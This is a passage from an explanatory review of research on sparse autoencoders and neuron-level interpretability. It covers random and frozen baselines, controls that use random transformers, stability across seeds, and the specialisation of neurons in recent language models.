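With 73,728 latents, 2,304 dimensions and k = 160, the cut-off is 2.85 and the average squared score above it is about 10. That makes S about 0.69 and the share explained about 41%. 160 random directions chosen without looking at the input would explain only 7%, so most of the reconstruction comes from having a large dictionary to choose from. The result is the same for any input, because random directions are spread evenly over the space. This SAE would therefore have an L0 of 160 and an explained variance of 0.41 even on pure noise.

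Data can also be easy to reconstruct because they vary in few directions. Simon and colleagues found that four directions account for 99% of the variance in the genomic model Evo1. Eight latents, one for each sign of each direction, could explain that 99% with four active at a time, even if the values along those directions were random noise.

A good control therefore needs the same covariance as the real activations, meaning the same variances and the same correlations between dimensions. If an SAE trained on real activations needs far fewer latents to reach the same explained variance as one trained on Gaussian noise with that covariance, the real activations have sparse structure that covariance can't explain.

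Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a simpler version of this comparison. They trained L1 SAEs with many penalty strengths on artificial data generated from known sparse features, and on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. They then compared the sparsity of the codes at each level of explained variance, measuring sparsity from the sizes of the activations instead of counting active latents. The codes for the sparse data were much sparser, so the method can detect sparse structure.

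The gap almost disappeared when the researchers first passed both datasets through a small network with random weights. The network's outputs had fairly sparse codes whether its inputs were sparse or Gaussian. With real word vectors, the gap was smaller than with the artificial data even before the random network was applied, and the network again made the codes sparser. A random network has learned no concepts, so sparse codes at a given explained variance are not enough to show that a network has learned any. However, the word-vector test used a single seed, and its Gaussian data did not match the covariance of the word vectors.

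### SAEs trained on random transformers

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content, because they had tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

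For SAEs, the obvious alternative is an untrained transformer (the type of network behind language models). Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they kept a model's trained weights but replaced the vector for each input token with new random noise each time the token appeared.

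A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. Given only a description and some text with highlighted tokens, it judged whether those tokens had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that description scores separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

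Explained variance followed much the same pattern. It was often far lower for the noise control than for the other SAEs, but similar for trained and random weights. With k, and therefore L0, fixed at 32, reconstruction distinguished text from noise much better than it distinguished a trained network from a random one.

One explanation is that random networks preserve sparsity already present in their input. Suppose an input is x = Fz, where the columns of F are feature directions and z is a sparse list of their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

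$$Wx = (WF)\,z$$

The feature directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before. Text is sparse because most words are absent from any given position, so an SAE trained on a random transformer can correctly learn a latent for a particular word. The latent is easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Chess positions may be different, because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. Heap and colleagues note that in an earlier study of chess models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models with trained weights than in models with random ones.

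To measure how much latents depend on particular words, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

Here q_v is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v, in the examples that activate it most. H is 0 if the latent fires on a single token, and about 2.1 if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in later layers. The noise control also had high entropy, so a latent that fires on many different words is good evidence of a learned concept only if a description can also predict where it fires.

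Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of latents across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs with several seeds on the trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. A large share of the latents for the trained model reappeared across seeds over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The stable share collapsed for the random copy, although many of its latents still had high description scores.

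One possible reason the word detectors differ between seeds is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so each seed could produce detectors for a different selection of words. If so, a wider dictionary might be more stable even on a random network. Stability is therefore a useful check on descriptions, but it doesn't prove that a latent reflects learned computation.

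### How well do frozen baselines match trained SAEs?

Instead of replacing the language model with a random one, Korznikov and colleagues kept the real model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder and biases train.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its start.
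- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

In the paper's headline results, the baselines match trained SAEs on automatic interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept from one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). Adam Coates and Andrew Ng reported a similar result in 2011, showing that image classifiers could do well with dictionaries of randomly chosen image patches, or even random weights, if the encoder was good.

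However, the probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline achieved both. These are the average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
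| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained SAE leads in every column except editing, where the soft-frozen decoder is 0.008 ahead. That difference has a standard error of about 0.036, so the test can't rule out a sizeable advantage for either one.

Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in most of the paper's own tests across three layers of two language models: all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so the other 19 results do not show that the baselines are equally good.

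A low score on the editing test is also weak evidence that the edits work. The score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves other facts, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 just by leaving the other facts intact. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. On Gemma, the frozen decoder scored 0.554, which is only 0.054 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE was 0.220 above it.

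The frozen decoder's explained variance of 0.570 also depends partly on real data, because the researchers drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. Uniformly drawn directions explained 43% of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma, 40% in layer 19, and 27% in Llama. The calculation for a random dictionary predicts 41% for both Gemma layers and 30% for Llama. A decoder with uniformly random directions therefore reconstructs a language model's activations about as well as it would noise. Matching the covariance raises the explained variance for layer 12 to 57%, and full training raises it to 85%.

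The soft-frozen decoder does much better, but calling it random is misleading. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of aligning exactly with an arbitrary feature, but a latent can be useful without exact alignment.

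The researchers also varied how far the decoder directions could move. The last row of this table is the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Detection, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
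| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing each decoder direction to turn by up to 18 degrees (a similarity of 0.95) raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. These small turns don't seem to affect one-latent detection, which makes sense because that test uses only the latents' activations. Chanin had similarly found that shuffling an SAE's decoder directions hardly changed its detection and automatic interpretation scores.

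Detection and interpretation tests depend most on the encoder, whose directions determine where latents fire. The two decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn, and only the frozen-encoder baseline fixes those directions. It had the lowest one-latent detection score of the three. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretation scores above 0.7, while the average score for the trained SAE was 0.90.

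The frozen-encoder result still supports a weaker version of the paper's argument. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5, so the SAE with random encoder directions achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. The test uses the most useful latent for each concept, and among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with the concept by luck. Some frozen-encoder latents also had sensible descriptions, such as words expressing kindness. A detection score of 0.64 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned a concept, even though it is well above chance.

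Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that designers train all three baselines alongside any new SAE, with several seeds, and compare the scores on each test separately. This would be more informative than comparing an SAE only with chance, as long as designers also check which part of the SAE each test depends on.

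### Does interpretability depend on L0?

Latents can become more monosemantic while L0 and reconstruction stay the same, as happened when Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty to TopK SAEs. The gain was large on only one of their three image models, so the effect depends on the network as well as the SAE.

Different measures of monosemanticity can favour different latents. A latent that fires on a single word has the lowest possible token entropy and is easy to describe, but it may represent nothing beyond that word. A latent for a broad concept can be just as monosemantic even though it fires on hundreds of different words. Gerasimov and colleagues found both stable and unstable latents with low and high token entropy. Some stable latents responded to a single word or a group of synonyms, and others to concepts that many different words can express. Unstable latents responded to punctuation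 or short fragments of words. Perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

Description scores may also favour narrow latents. Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size in nearly all the models they tested, but the larger models also had wider SAEs. The researchers suggest that latents in a wider dictionary are more specific, which makes it easier to tell where they fire. Increasing the width at a fixed L0 lowers the average firing rate, so a wider SAE could score higher even if its latents don't match the network's own features any better.

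Sparser SAEs are not always more interpretable. Lowering L0 lowers the average firing rate, but it can make latents mix correlated features. Such a latent may still have a convincing description if its features often occur together. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison also showed that the best design varies with L0.

### Interpretable latents and useful latents

Interpretability is often a means to an end, such as detecting harmful text or changing a model's behaviour (steering). However, an SAE's interpretation score is a weak guide to which SAE will steer best. Across the 90 SAEs that Wang, Hu and colleagues scored on both automatic interpretation and steering, the Kendall rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30. If there are no ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better interpretation score also steered better, compared with 50% if the scores were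 unrelated.

Simple methods often work better than SAEs when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer. In 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers that use SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. It included tasks with little data, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels, where one might expect a dictionary of concepts to help. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve the results. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues from the same year, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after its own negative results.

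The same year, Peng, Movva and colleagues defended SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Training a classifier for harmful intent requires labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of harmful intent. An SAE needs no labels, and a researcher can read through its latents to find concepts that nobody had thought to test for. On this view, an SAE can do worse than a classifier on a known concept and still be useful for finding unknown ones.

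SAEs can be used to look for unknown concepts, which is a good reason not to judge them only by their performance on labelled ones, but this use makes controls more important. Without labels to check a latent against, the main evidence is often its description, and latents from random transformers can have convincing descriptions too. A single SAE may also miss the concept, because many interpretable latents appear with only some seeds. Before treating a latent as a discovery, a researcher could check whether it reappears with other seeds and whether changing it affects the model's output as the description predicts.

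Some research teams are also moving away from complete inventories of a model's features. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into interpretable components (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. The team's stated reasons are mostly urgent safety needs, so the change is not direct evidence that SAEs have failed.

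### How specialised are single neurons?

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. By late 2026, several studies had found neurons to be much more specialised than they had seemed, although nobody had trained them with a sparsity penalty. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

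These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the analysis includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It would be called monosemantic if only its strong activations were considered, but might not be if the weak ones were included. Cammarata suggests that many neurons start with one pattern and add related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

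Neurons can also look polysemantic because researchers usually study what activates them and not what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automatic description of the neuron's activations does not mention the shared name. A measure of monosemanticity based only on inputs would give this neuron a low score.

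Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject, and SAE latents from transformers with random weights can also pass tests of this kind.

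A second test is more convincing because it involves the network's behaviour. The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles, and the descriptions worked best when the neurons fired strongly.

The same study also used a more informative measure of sparsity than L0 alone: how much worse the model's predictions become when only the strongest neurons remain active. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen for each token increased the prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai found that, with the same limit on the increase in loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A large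 model can therefore be sparse by percentage and still use far too many neurons on each token for a person to examine.

Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so they may respond to few distinct tokens because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The effect may be weaker in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, where routing depends less on which token is present.

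Interpretable neurons have also been useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training a dictionary or using labelled examples. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Like SAE latents, neurons seem most useful for detection when no labels are available.

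Some researchers dispute the more optimistic conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Even if most neurons have one clear function, researchers would still need to learn how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.
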